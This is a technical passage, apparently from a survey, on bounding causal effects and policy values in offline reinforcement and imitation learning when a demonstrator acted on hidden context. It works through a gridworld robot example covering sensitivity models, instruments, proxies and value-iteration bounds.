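To apply the theorem to the running example, suppose that every episode starts in [0,2] and that a robot whose first "up" fails returns there for a second attempt. The context lasts for both attempts, and the demonstrator behaves as before. The expected counts in 100,000 episodes are as follows.

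| Event | u = 0 | u = 1 | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode starts | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| First action is "up" | 14,000 | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| First "up" fails | 4,200 | 7,600 | 11,800 |
| Second action is also "up" | 2,940 | 760 | 3,700 |
| Second "up" succeeds | 2,058 | 38 | 2,096 |

The learner is estimating how often a second "up" succeeds after a first one has failed. The true probability is 0.098, but the naive estimate is 2,096 / 3,700, or 0.57.

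The natural bounds also fail. They run from 0.18 to 0.86 when applied to the 11,800 episodes with a failed first attempt. The demonstrator tries "up" mainly when u = 0, so u = 0 in 36% of its failures, whereas it would be 0 in only 7% of the failures of a learner that always tries "up".

For the sequence bounds, we need the largest share of episodes in which a first "up" could have failed. It succeeded in 10,200 recorded episodes and could have failed in all the others, so Γ = 0.898. The second attempt succeeded in 2,096 episodes and failed in 1,604. The bounds are

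0.02096 / 0.898 = 0.023 and 1 − 0.01604 / 0.898 = 0.982.

This interval contains 0.098 but excludes very little. The log is consistent with a world where "up" would have failed on both attempts whenever the demonstrator avoided it, and in that world the true probability equals the interval's lower end.

To bound only the chance that a plan of up to two attempts succeeds, the learner can treat the whole plan as one action. Among the episodes in which the demonstrator followed the plan, 10,200 + 2,096 succeeded and 1,604 failed. The chance of success is therefore between 0.123 and 0.984, and its true value is 0.26.

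Both calculations require complete episodes with the steps in order. Zhang and Zavlanos need only a log of unordered single steps, from which we couldn't tell whether an attempt was the first or the second. Such a log is enough when contexts last one step, but we can't use it for these calculations when contexts last a whole episode.

### Why the bounds weaken with length

Subtracting the lower bound from the upper one gives the width of the interval:

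1 − P(s̄ᵢ, āᵢ) / Γ(s̄ᵢ, āᵢ₋₁).

The numerator is the share of recorded episodes that match the learner's entire history, including its latest action. Each new step removes the episodes in which the demonstrator chose a different action from the learner. The denominator falls only when recorded episodes rule the sequence out, so the ratio tends towards zero and the width towards one.

For a fixed plan that ignores the states, the width of the interval for the average return equals the full range of returns times the share of episodes that depart from the plan. The widths below assume that the demonstrator agrees with the plan with probability 0.7 at each step, independently of earlier steps.

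| Number of steps | Episodes that match the plan | Width as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 51% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 99.9% |

Collecting more episodes increases the number that match the plan but not their share. A demonstrator that agrees with the plan 99% of the time at each step would match it throughout about 90% of ten-step episodes. Long sequences are therefore manageable if the plan stays close to what the demonstrator usually does.

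A lasting context also affects which episodes match. If the demonstrator in the running example had ten chances to choose "up", it would do so every time in only about 0.6% of episodes. Almost all of these matching episodes would have u = 0, so they would be unrepresentative.

Bareinboim and colleagues compute the bounds for a simulated two-stage treatment with two options at each stage. The intervals average 0.50 in width for the state after the first treatment and 0.78 for the final outcome. Several of the final-outcome intervals cover more than 99% of the possible range. The narrowest first-stage interval, from 0.419 to 0.434, is so narrow because the simulated doctor almost always chose that treatment for that group of patients.

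### How lasting contexts affect policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that another policy generated. Researchers in this field have compared the two kinds of context directly. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a small bias in each decision accumulates.

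A fair coin determines the outcome of an episode, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The demonstrator sees the coin and then makes a series of choices between two actions. Neither action affects the outcome, so every plan has a true value of 0.5. In one setting of the example, the demonstrator picks action 1 with probability 0.59 after heads and 0.41 after tails. The standard estimate of the value of "always take action 1" is the share of heads among the episodes in which the demonstrator did so. This estimate is 0.59 with one decision per episode, 0.85 with five and 0.97 with ten.

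The odds of heads in the matching episodes grow exponentially with the number of decisions because the same coin influences every decision. If a new coin were tossed before each decision and the outcome were the average of the tosses, the estimate would stay at 0.59 for any number of decisions.

Namkoong and colleagues consider the sequence bounds of Zhang and Bareinboim (2019) too conservative for evaluating policies without further experiments. They instead assume that the hidden context affects only one decision, and only to a limited degree. In sepsis treatment, for example, unrecorded illnesses may influence whether a doctor gives antibiotics on arrival, while later decisions follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. Under this assumption, they obtain useful bounds in simulations of sepsis and autism treatment.

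Namkoong and colleagues' bounds allow the context to last, and Bruns-Smith tested how much looser this makes them. In four simulated tasks, a hidden context influenced only the first decision. The table compares Namkoong and colleagues' lower bounds on a policy's value with Bruns-Smith's, which assume one-step contexts.

| Task | Value without confounding | Lower bound, context may last | Lower bound, one-step context |
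|---|---|---|---|
| 3-state toy problem | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 8-state graph | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 22-state task | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
| 16-state grid | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

Persistence probably explains only part of these gaps. The two methods limit the demonstrator's use of the context in different ways, and Bruns-Smith's method also limits how strongly the context can affect transitions. When Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same numerical limit on the demonstrator, the other method's bounds improved for the toy problem and the graph but were still unusable for the remaining two tasks.

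Kausik and colleagues prove that one-step contexts can also leave a policy's value almost completely unknown. They consider episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a one-step context that affects transitions but not rewards. They construct two such worlds that produce identical data, but the same policy earns nearly H more in one than in the other. Without a limit on the demonstrator's use of the context, the uncertainty can therefore grow in proportion to episode length.

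Lasting contexts can also make estimates wrong when the demonstrator ignores the context entirely, as in an example by Kausik and colleagues. With one-step contexts, the naive estimates would be correct. But when the context has memory, fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that works backwards from the last step by regression, can be badly wrong even with unlimited data. In their example, the true value grows in proportion to H, while the estimate grows no faster than the logarithm of H.

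This happens for the same reason that the plan for the red goal looked better than it was. Regression on the current state and action treats the future as if it did not depend on the past. Bruns-Smith notes that importance sampling, which reweights whole episodes instead of single steps, remains valid when the demonstrator ignores the context.

### Recovering the context from complete episodes

A context that stays fixed can also be easier to handle than one that changes at every step, because every transition in an episode provides evidence about the same u. Kausik and colleagues use it to group the demonstrator's episodes by context. They then estimate the policy's value within each group and average the estimates, weighted by each group's share of the episodes. With enough data, this gives the correct value instead of an interval.

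For the result to hold, any two contexts must differ noticeably in the next-state probabilities for at least one state and action, and the demonstrator must regularly visit that state and take that action in both contexts. The episodes must be long compared with the time it takes for the starting state to largely stop affecting where the process is, a requirement that Kausik and colleagues prove is unavoidable. The demonstrator must also have covered the states and actions that the new policy would use.

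They tested the method on simulated sepsis patients whose diabetes status they had hidden. They also withheld glucose levels from the grouping step, because these would have revealed who had diabetes. Over episodes of 60 steps, the method estimated values much more accurately than fitted Q-evaluation that ignored the hidden context.

In the running example, five attempts at "up" would be enough to identify the context in most episodes. A rule that assigns an episode to u = 0 if at least two of the five attempts succeed would be right about 98% of the time. But few episodes would contain five attempts, because a robot that succeeds normally walks on into the red goal. For shorter episodes, the learner may have only the wide sequence bounds.

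### When the learner meets different contexts

All these methods assume that each context occurs as often in the learner's episodes as in the demonstrator's. This may be false if the demonstrator worked in another season or hospital. In the running example with one-step contexts, the natural bounds on the success rate are 0.102 and 0.882. If u = 0 occurs on less than 8% of the learner's visits instead of 20%, the true success rate drops below 0.102, outside these bounds.

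A learner that can limit the change in frequencies can widen the interval to allow for it. Suppose that no context is more than κ times rarer on the learner's visits than on the demonstrator's. If the original bounds on a probability are L and U, the new ones are

L / κ and 1 − (1 − U) / κ.

This works because each context that contributed to a success or a failure in the demonstrator's average has at least 1/κ as much weight in the learner's average. The same correction handles selection by route. If the demonstrator reached [0,2] only when u = 0, that context is one-fifth as common for the learner. With κ = 5, the invalid interval of 0.49 to 0.79 widens to 0.098 to 0.958, which contains 0.18. The learner cannot determine κ from the log, so it has to justify the value another way.

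*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that tries to imitate an expert when context frequencies change. The learner sees the context while acting, but the expert's records omit both the context and the rewards. It uses these records and its own interaction with the environment.

If the frequencies have not changed, the learner can narrow the search to policies that reproduce the expert's overall frequencies of states and actions. It cannot narrow the search further, because each deterministic policy in this set is optimal for some reward function.

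If the frequencies may have changed by an unknown amount, imitation can fail completely. Suppose an expert takes the left path on 70% of days and the right path on the rest, and the wind does not affect where the paths lead. Left may be the expert's choice for windy days, if 70% of its days were windy, or for calm days, if 70% were calm. A learner that sees the wind but doesn't know how many of the expert's days were windy cannot tell which policy to copy, and the wrong one could take the worse path every day. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity always exists when transitions do not depend on the context and there are at least as many contexts as actions.

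The outcome is different when the reward does not depend on the context. They prove that if the expert's data include every context the learner will meet, any deterministic policy that reproduces the expert's state and action frequencies is optimal. Context-dependent transitions can help here because the expert's movements then carry information about the missing context.

The expert's data also remain useful under an unknown shift if the learner can observe rewards in its own environment. Tennenholtz and colleagues reweight the expert's trajectories so that their state and action frequencies match the learner's current ones as closely as possible. The learner then maximises its own reward while staying close to the reweighted data. They prove that this procedure can converge to an optimal policy, but the proof requires the learner to see the context when it acts, so the guarantee does not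 extend to Zhang and Zavlanos's learner.

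## Assumptions and extra data that narrow the bounds

The natural bounds are wide because the log contains no information about v, the distribution of outcomes that action a would have produced on visits where the demonstrator chose another action. A learner can restrict v by making assumptions about how the demonstrator chose, or by collecting data that are informative about the context. The calculations below use one-step contexts unless otherwise stated.

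### Limiting the context's influence on the demonstrator

A sensitivity model limits how strongly the context can sway the demonstrator. The usual limit applies to odds, where a probability p has odds p / (1 − p). For a sensitivity parameter Λ of at least 1, the model requires in every context that

1/Λ ≤ [P(a | s, u) / (1 − P(a | s, u))] / [P(a | s) / (1 − P(a | s))] ≤ Λ.

When Λ = 1, the demonstrator ignores the context. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) and *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) apply the limit Λ to sequential decisions.

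By Bayes' rule, the odds ratio equals the share of context u among visits where the demonstrator chose a, divided by its share among the other visits. In the running example, u = 0 in 140 of the 220 visits with an attempt at "up" and in 60 of the 780 without one, so the ratio is 0.636 / 0.077, or about 8.3. If no context is more than Λ times as common in one group as in the other, the same holds for every outcome of the action:

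P(s′ | s, a) / Λ ≤ v(s′) ≤ Λ P(s′ | s, a).

Putting these limits into the mixture formula gives the form that Bruns-Smith and Zhou use:

P(a | s) + (1 − P(a | s)) / Λ ≤ P(s′ | s, do(a)) / P(s′ | s, a) ≤ P(a | s) + Λ (1 − P(a | s)).

The probabilities must also sum to one. For "up" from [0,2] with Λ = 2, the lower factor is 0.22 + 0.39 = 0.61. The chance of moving up is then at least 0.61 × 0.464 = 0.283, and the chance of moving down is at least 0.61 × 0.536 = 0.327. The chance of moving up is therefore between 0.283 and 1 − 0.327 = 0.673.

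| Limit Λ | Interval for the success of "up" | Contains the true 0.18? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 (the naive estimate) | No |
| 2 | 0.28 to 0.67 | No |
| 4.6 | 0.18 to 0.79 | Just |
| 8.3 | 0.15 to 0.83 | Yes |
| No limit | 0.10 to 0.88 | Yes |

Unless one of the outcomes is rare, the width is (1 − P(a | s))(1 − 1/Λ). A limit of Λ = 2 halves the natural width, while the correct limit of 8.3 removes only 12% of it. The interval contains the true value once Λ reaches 4.6, which is below the correct limit, because "up" would have worked on 10% of the visits where the demonstrator avoided it, and the recorded 46% is 4.6 times that.

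The gain is much larger for rare outcomes. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action on 22% of visits and crashes in 1% of those cases. The natural bounds put the chance of a crash between 0.2% and 78%, and setting Λ = 2 narrows this range to between 0.6% and 1.8%. However, the limit narrows the range by ruling out a demonstrator that avoids the action exactly when it would crash, which is what a skilled demonstrator would try to do.

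An analyst cannot use the log to rule out any value of Λ, since every interval in the table contains the naive estimate. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest comparing the hidden context with recorded variables. An analyst might find that knowing the battery level changes the robot's odds of choosing "up" by at most a factor of 2, and argue that nothing unrecorded matters more. This argument would fail in the running example, because the demonstrator acts mainly on the unrecorded context.

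Sometimes the analyst can derive the limit instead. If the operator knows that the demonstrator explores, and so chooses every action with probability between 0.1 and 0.7 in every context, then the odds of "up" can be at most 8.3 times their average, which is enough to justify the interval from 0.15 to 0.83.

A single limit for every action must be large enough for the most strongly confounded one. At [0,2] the demonstrator's use of "right" requires a limit of 12.4, which would widen the interval for "up" to 0.13–0.85. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that their bounds can be loose with more than two actions. The method limits each action separately, although in any context a higher probability for one action leaves less for the others.

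An analyst who cannot defend a particular Λ can calculate how large it must be before a conclusion fails. For example, naive planning ranks the red goal above the green one. If the same Λ applies to "up" at both [0,2] and [4,2], and the naive estimates are recalculated from the stated policy, this ranking holds in every permitted model only up to a Λ of about 1.6. A ranking with such a low threshold deserves little trust when the demonstrator was chosen for its ability to read the conditions.

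Kallus and Zhou tested the limit on a random walk between two states. The demonstrator takes one action with probability 1/4 in one context and 3/4 in the other, which looks like a fair coin toss in the log. The true odds ratio is exactly 3, and with a limit of 3 their bounds contained the true long-run reward for every transition model they tried. (The paper exchanges the labels of its lower and upper limits on the inverse probabilities, so anyone who implements the formulas should swap them back.)

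Kallus and Zhou's method requires "memoryless" confounding, which means that for each state, the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the demonstrator's must be the same in every context. Contexts redrawn at each step meet this condition. A context fixed for each individual does not meet it in general, although Kallus and Zhou write that it does. For example, the condition fails if the demonstrator reaches [0,2] only when u = 0 but the learner reaches it in both contexts.

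When the context persists across decisions, even a modest limit on its influence at each decision can allow a large error in the estimate. In the coin example of Namkoong and colleagues, the demonstrator's odds differ from their average by a factor of only 1.44 at each decision, but after ten decisions the estimate is almost twice the true value.

### Assuming that the demonstrator chooses well

The natural bounds allow for a demonstrator that avoids an action whenever it would have been the best one. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that on the occasions when the demonstrator chose action j, no other action would have earned more on average. On those occasions action a would therefore have earned at most E[r | s, j]. Summing over everything the demonstrator chose gives

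E[r | s, do(a)] ≤ Σⱼ P(j | s) E[r | s, j].

The right-hand side is the demonstrator's own average reward, so no fixed action can beat the demonstrator. The lower bound does not change.

Their example has two actions and two equally common contexts. The expert picks the better action for the context 90% of the time. The rewards in the table follow from the averages Liu and colleagues report.

| | Reward if u = 0 | Reward if u = 1 | True average | Logged average | Natural bounds | With the cap |
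|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 5.5 to 10.5 | 5.5 to 6.85 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.35 to 7.35 | 2.35 to 6.85 |

Action 1 is better for a learner that cannot see the context, but action 0 looks almost three times as good in the log because the expert takes it mainly when u = 1, when both actions earn high rewards. Copying the expert's proportions does not help much either, since a learner that takes each action half the time without seeing u earns 6.25.

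The assumption holds here. When the expert chose action 0, it earned 10 on average and would have earned 9.3 with action 1. When it chose action 1, it earned 3.7 on average and would have earned 2.0 with action 0. The cap is the expert's overall average, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.7 = 6.85. It shortens the interval for action 0 from 5 to 1.35 but the interval for action 1 only from 5 to 4.5, so the intervals still don't determine which action is better.

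The log and the assumption together never rule out any action as optimal. For any action a, they are consistent with a world in which a would have matched the demonstrator's reward on every visit. In that world a reaches the cap, so it is at least as good as every other action. Because such a world always exists, the cap never falls below an action's natural lower bound, and the data cannot contradict the assumption.

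Liu and colleagues also applied the cap to a simulated racing car. The expert's input includes whether the track ahead is straight (70% of episodes) or curved, while the learner gets only what its sensors detect nearby. The researchers trained the expert separately on each track and grouped its drives into two behaviours.

| Behaviour | Average return in the log | True average return | Capped bounds |
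|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-track driving | 0.479 | −0.10 | −0.89 to 0.407 |
| Curved-track driving | 0.244 | 0.22 | −2.69 to 0.407 |

The naive ranking is wrong again because straight-track driving does badly on a curve. Without the cap, the only upper limit on a return would be 1, and the upper ends of the intervals would be about 0.64 and 0.77. The cap improves on these bounds, and it is credible here because the expert was trained to near its best on each track. But the two intervals still overlap almost completely.

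The assumption fails for a demonstrator that explores. At [0,3], Zhang and Zavlanos's robot moves up into the red goal on 70% of visits and earns 1.2. On the other 30% it explores and earns −1, so its exploratory moves are worse than moving up, contrary to the assumption. Its average immediate reward there is 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.54, which is also the natural lower bound. The capped interval therefore contains only 0.54 and excludes the true reward of 1.2 for entering the goal.

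If the operator knows how often the demonstrator explores, a looser cap is available. Suppose a share ε of its choices are uniformly random and the rest are the best for the context. Let D be its average reward and G the average reward of always choosing the best action for the context. No fixed action can earn more than G, and D is at least (1 − ε)G + ε r_min, so

E[r | s, do(a)] ≤ (D − ε r_min) / (1 − ε).

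A demonstrator that picks among all four actions at random on 40% of visits has the stated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. The cap at [0,3] is then (0.54 + 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.57. The interval becomes 0.54 to 1.57, which contains the true value and is less than a third as wide as the natural interval of 0.54 to 3.84.

For transitions, the learner could assume that an action succeeds at least as often when the demonstrator chooses it as it would have when the demonstrator chose something else. Then v cannot exceed the recorded success rate, so the naive estimate becomes the upper bound. For "up" from [0,2], the interval shrinks to 0.102–0.464 and still contains 0.18. The assumption is plausible and narrows the interval considerably, but it does not follow from competence alone. For the careful driver who brakes mainly in danger, the naive estimate is too low to be an upper bound.

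### Instruments

An instrument is a recorded variable that changes the demonstrator's action for reasons unrelated to the hidden context. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) lists the three standard conditions. The instrument must be associated with the action (relevance), affect the outcome only through the action (exclusion), and be independent of the hidden context (exogeneity).

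Under these conditions the true effect is the same at every value z of the instrument, so the natural bounds calculated at each value must all contain it. The learner can keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound:

max over z of P(s′, a | s, z) ≤ P(s′ | s, do(a)) ≤ min over z of [P(s′, a | s, z) + 1 − P(a | s, z)].

Suppose a dispatcher tosses a coin at each visit to [0,2] and, on heads, asks the demonstrator to try "up". The request raises the demonstrator's probability of trying from 0.7 to 0.9 when u = 0, and from 0.1 to 0.6 when u = 1. In 1,000 visits with a request, the demonstrator makes 660 attempts and succeeds 150 times, which gives bounds of 0.15 and 0.49. Visits without a request give the usual 0.10 to 0.88, so the combined interval is 0.15 to 0.49, less than half as wide as before. The interval narrows as the demonstrator obeys more often, and with full obedience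 the dispatcher has run an experiment. Balke and Pearl's linear program for imperfect compliance uses the same information and can sometimes give a narrower interval than this intersection.

Many applications of instruments report a single number instead. The basic estimator divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the action. Here the request raises the rate of attempting "up" from 0.22 to 0.66. Only those attempts can move the robot up from this cell, and the overall rate of moving up rises from 0.102 to 0.150. The ratio is 0.048 / 0.44, or 0.11, which is below the true 0.18 and outside the interval just derived. It measures the success rate on the extra attempts that the request caused, 91% of which came when u = 1. The ratio would equal the average effect if the success rate were the same in both contexts, but here it is 0.05 in one and 0.7 in the other.

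Instruments usually fail on exclusion or exogeneity. A request might make the demonstrator hurry, which would affect the outcome directly. Or the dispatcher might make requests only when u = 0, while the other visits keep their usual mix of contexts. The visits with a request would then give an interval of 0.63 to 0.73. This lies inside the other visits' interval of 0.10 to 0.88, so the learner would see no contradiction and would report a narrow interval that excludes the truth. If the intervals did not overlap, the learner would know that one of the conditions was false.

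Earlier states in the log cannot serve as instruments in the transfer problem. The demonstrator's action depends only on the current state and the context. With one-step contexts, an earlier state therefore has no influence on the action once the current state is fixed, so relevance fails. With an episode-long context, the earlier states reflect a route that the demonstrator chose because of u, so exogeneity fails.

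Zeng and colleagues do use earlier states, but their purpose is to recover the demonstrator's policy when a hidden variable disturbs the recorded actions. Steady wind, for example, affects both a quadcopter's heading and, through earlier actions, its position, so regressing actions on positions mixes the effect of the wind with the pilot's policy. A state from before the disturbance began is a valid instrument because it influences the current state but is independent of the disturbance.

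The difficulty is knowing which earlier state to use as an instrument. An earlier method by Swamy and colleagues (2022) uses the immediately preceding state, which is correct if each disturbance affects only two consecutive actions. When Zeng and colleagues let each disturbance affect three, that method's performance fell substantially. Their own method uses the data to test each earlier state as a candidate. It fits a function of the current state so that the remaining part of the action averages zero given the candidate, and accepts the candidate if this remainder and the candidate are also statistically independent. They prove that the test identifies valid instruments in linear models with non-Gaussian noise and, under a further condition, in nonlinear models. If the model is linear and Gaussian, every candidate passes, including invalid ones.

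The method recovers what the demonstrator does in each visible state, apart from the disturbance. It does not estimate an action's reward or the state it leads to, so even a perfect result would not solve the learner's problem here. The method also assumes that the hidden variable's effect is added to the action, which suits wind on a quadcopter better than a demonstrator that sees the wind and picks a different route.

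### Proxies for the context

The log may contain imperfect measurements of the context even if it omits the context itself. Suppose the log in the running example also includes two weather reports. Each matches u 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Neither report affects the robot's movement, and the demonstrator, which sees u directly, ignores both.

Treating one report as if it were the context leaves some of the confounding in place, because the report is sometimes wrong. The success rate of "up" is 0.62 when the report is 0 and 0.25 when it is 1. Weighting these rates by each reading's share of all visits (32% and 68%) gives 0.37, which is closer to the truth than 0.46 but still twice the true value.

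With two reports, the learner can correct for the errors. It splits the 220 attempts by the first report and looks at the second.

| Visits considered | Second report reads 0 | Success rate of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts where the first report reads 0 | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Attempts where the first report reads 1 | 38.3% | 0.248 |
| All visits | 32.0% | to be found |

With two contexts, both columns change linearly with the share of the group that has u = 0, so the success rate is a linear function of the second report's readings. The line through the first two rows gives the true value, 0.18, at 32%. The learner finds this value without observing u or knowing how accurate the reports are.

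The general version, called proximal causal inference, uses an action-side proxy Z (the first report) and an outcome-side proxy W (the second). The learner looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies

E[h(W) | s, a, Z = z] = E[r | s, a, Z = z] for every z,

and then calculates E[r | s, do(a)] as the average of h(W) over all visits to s. In the example, h is 0.92 when the second report reads 0 and −0.17 when it reads 1. It need not look like a probability.

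For this to work, W must not depend on the action or on Z once the context is known, and Z may affect the outcome only through the context and the action. The proxies must also be informative enough. When they take finitely many values, this is a rank condition: the table of W's frequencies for each value of Z must be invertible, and each proxy needs at least as many distinguishable readings as there are contexts. For continuous variables, the corresponding condition is called completeness. If there are three contexts and the reports distinguish only two, the calculation will still produce a number, but it will generally be wrong.

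Weak proxies make the answer sensitive to small errors well before the condition fails. If the first report were right only 55% of the time, the first two rows of the table would have almost the same share of zeros (61% and 55%), and the learner would have to extend the line a long way to reach 32%. An error of one percentage point in either success rate would shift the answer by four or five points, compared with at most 1.2 points for the 80% report.

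Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, extend bridge functions to sequential decisions. Their action-side proxy is the previous observation and action, which complete trajectories already contain, but the outcome-side proxy must be an additional variable. For medical data, they suggest the choice of hospital or information that becomes available only after treatment. A bridge function for long-run value then solves an equation like Bellman's, but one that holds on average given the previous and current observations and actions.

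One application of the method uses a German panel study of families to look for policies that improve long-term relationship satisfaction. The action might be the time a person spends with family, and the proxies might include housing, education and working conditions. The requirements for proxies are hard to meet. For example, long shifts directly limit the time someone can spend with family, so working conditions are a valid proxy only if the hidden state already includes whatever links them to family time.

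A past observation can serve as a proxy only if the context lasts more than one step. When the context lasts a single step, the previous observation carries no information about the current context, so the proxy-based correction that Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested on simulated intensive care does not work. Both proxies then have to come from the same step, like the two weather reports.

Their method is also limited to correcting the rewards. It keeps the transition frequencies in the demonstrator's data, so in the running example it would still put the success rate of "up" at 0.46.

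The invertibility condition is a more basic problem, because it fails whenever there is more than one context. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos treat the recorded condition and the context together as the full state, and use the previous and current recorded conditions as its two proxies. Their simulated patients have four recorded conditions and two risk profiles, which makes eight full states, but each observation takes only four values. The matrices that the theorem inverts are therefore four by eight or eight by four, so they have no inverse. The theorem does not cover their own example and cannot explain the better multi-step predictions in their simulation. Li, Han and colleagues avoid the mismatch by holding the current observation fixed, so that the proxies have to distinguish only what remains hidden. This is why they need the additional variable.

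### A little randomised or labelled data

If someone else chooses the action at random, the arrow from u to a disappears and ordinary averages are correct. Even a small randomised sample helps, and combining it with the log can narrow the bounds further. Suppose an operator tries "up" on 100 randomly chosen visits to [0,2] and succeeds 18 times. With the Hoeffding margin of 0.136 used above, the trial alone puts the success rate between 0.04 and 0.32. A long log rules out anything below 0.102, so the combined interval is 0.10 to 0.32.

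The operator can do better if the demonstrator announces its choice before acting. The log already shows how "up" performs when the demonstrator chooses it, so only the other visits need testing. The operator overrides the demonstrator on some of those and estimates

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = 0.102 + 0.78 × (success rate on the overridden visits).

Since the log supplies part of the answer, this design needs only about 37% as many attempts as a fully randomised trial for the same precision. However, every test tries an action that an expert advised against, which may be acceptable for a robot on a grid but could be unethical for a patient.

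Some logs contain unmarked random actions that amount to a randomised trial. If Zhang and Zavlanos's demonstrator explores by picking among all four actions at random on 40% of visits, about 100 of every 1,000 visits to [0,2] are random attempts at "up", and 18% of those succeed. An extra column marking exploratory moves would therefore identify the true success rate exactly in a long enough log. For anyone who can still change what a demonstrator records, adding this column is probably the easiest remedy, and it doesn't reveal the context.

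The other option is to label the context, so that the learner can measure the success rate in each context and weight it by P(u). Only part of the log needs labels. Suppose someone recovers the context for a random 200 of the visits to [0,2], perhaps from a weather archive. On average, 40 of these visits have u = 0 and include 28 attempts at "up", while 160 have u = 1 and include 16 attempts. The estimate is about as precise as one from 60 randomised attempts. Most of its error comes from the 16 attempts with u = 1, because the demonstrator rarely tried "up" in that context.

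If the demonstrator had never tried "up" when u = 1, labeling every visit would still leave an interval. The success rate of 0.7 in the other context would contribute 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the unknown part could add between 0 and 0.8, so the interval would run from 0.14 to 0.94. The labels must also capture everything the demonstrator acted on. If an archive records wind speed but the demonstrator also watched for gusts, some confounding remains. The analyst can then apply a sensitivity model within each wind speed, where a smaller Λ is easier to defend because it only has to account for the gusts.

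Extra data often come from a simulator, a clinical trial or another hospital. Liao and colleagues study a learner with several such sources, none of which is sufficient alone. For example, one might contain an instrument and another might contain proxies. Their causal graph uses extra nodes to mark every mechanism that may differ between a source and the learner's environment. The learner can take a relationship it needs from a source if none of these differences can affect that relationship. It then solves equations for bridge functions to obtain the rewards and transitions in its own environment.

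The result requires a correct graph and completeness conditions like those for proxies. In their contextual bandit setting, where one decision does not affect the next, the learned policy's shortfall decreases at the standard rate of one over the square root of the sample size when linear functions describe the quantities involved. The graph is not easy to check. Liao and colleagues point out that simulators leave out rare disturbances and that patients in trials differ from the patients a hospital treats. If the graph omits such a difference, the extra data will bias the answer, however much of it there is.

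## From bounds on the model to bounds on long-run value

A robot's choice of route depends on the value function, so an interval for a single move is not enough to make that choice. When the learner has only intervals for rewards and transition probabilities, many models fit the log. These models can give the same state very different values, and the learner needs the lowest and highest of them.

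### Optimising over every model at once

Zhang and Zavlanos start from a linear program that d'Epenoux published in 1963. For a known model, the optimal value function is the smallest function V that satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)  for every s and a.

Minimising a weighted sum Σ c(s) V(s) under these constraints therefore gives the optimal value of every state, whatever positive weights c(s) we choose.

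They then treat the model itself as unknown. For the upper bound they solve

maximise over r and P:  [ minimise over V:  Σ c(s) V(s) ]

where every reward and every probability must lie in its interval, and the probabilities for each state and action must sum to one. For the lower bound they minimise over r and P as well. The constraints now multiply an unknown P by an unknown V, so the problem is quadratic. The upper bound also has a maximum outside a minimum. Zhang and Zavlanos remove the inner minimum by replacing it with its dual, an equivalent maximisation problem. Existing software accepts the resulting programs, but they are much harder to solve than linear ones.

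A further complication is that the program maximises a sum over states, and the model with the highest sum need not give the highest value at any particular state. Their Theorem 3.1 corrects for this. If V* is the solution of the program and R_min is the lowest reward, the highest possible value of s is at most

V*(s) + Σ [c(s̃) / c(s)] × [V*(s̃) − R_min / (1 − γ)],

where the sum runs over all other states s̃. The model that is best for s cannot have a larger weighted sum than the solution. Its values at the other states cannot be lower than R_min / (1 − γ), the return from earning the lowest reward forever. Together these two facts limit how much higher the value of s could be. A matching correction lowers the lower bound.

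The correction can be very large. On the five-by-five grid, R_min / (1 − γ) is −10. If V* is −2 at each of the other 24 cells and all weights are equal, the correction adds 24 × 8 = 192 to the upper bound, although no return on this grid can exceed 10. Making c(s) a thousand times larger than the other weights reduces the correction to 0.19, but the learner then has to solve a separate program for every cell. Zhang and Zavlanos avoided both problems in their own experiments because they had bounds at only a few state-action pairs and could find the value bounds in closed form.

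### One model is extreme at every state

With one-step contexts, neither the quadratic program nor the correction is necessary. The log restricts each pair of state and action separately, so a model can combine any permitted reward and transition probabilities for one pair with any permitted ones for another. A simple iteration then finds the upper bound:

1. Start with any guess for the value of each state.
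2. For every state and action, choose the permitted reward and transition probabilities that make r + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) as large as possible.
3. Set the new value of each state to the largest of these results over its actions, and return to step 2.

Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 at most about 0.5% of the initial error remains after 50 passes. The values converge to a function V_high that the iteration no longer changes. The step 2 choices at V_high form a single permitted model, and V_high is its optimal value function.

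The model that the iteration finds gives every state its highest optimal value among the permitted models, whatever the weights c(s). If we start from V_high and apply one pass with another permitted model's rewards and probabilities, no state's value rises, because step 2 already uses the most favourable ones. Further passes cannot raise the values either, and they converge to the other model's optimal values, which are therefore no higher than V_high at any state. Choosing the least favourable rewards and probabilities in step 2 gives the lower bound V_low in the same way.

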